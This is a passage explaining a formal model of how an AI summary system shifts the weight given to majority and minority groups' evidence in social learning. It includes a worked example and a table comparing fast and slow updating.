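Suppose three quarters of the population belong to a majority group, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The best estimate would give the majority's evidence 75% of the weight. Without the AI system, it gets 88%, because the majority mostly hears itself. If everyone gives the AI summary a weight of 30%, the paper's formula yields the following shares:

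| Majority's share of the system's data | Fast updating ($\rho=0.1$) | Slow updating ($\rho=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 77% |
| 95% | 92% | 94% |

With representative data, the system improves on ordinary conversation, and slow updating helps because the summary stays closer to people's original estimates. With data mostly from the majority, the system makes learning worse whether it updates quickly or slowly. Designers seldom know exactly how segregated a population is or who relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some choices of data weights improve learning across the whole range of such conditions they consider if updating is slower than a certain threshold, but essentially none do if it is faster. Separate systems that each learn about one topic from the group with first-hand knowledge of it improve learning on every topic, compared with having no system. Replacing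 them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

This process loses content because the minority's evidence loses influence. The model contains estimates but no levels of confidence, so it can't represent overconfidence. Overconfidence could arise later if someone surveys the population and treats a thousand matching estimates as independent, even though each already includes the same AI summary.
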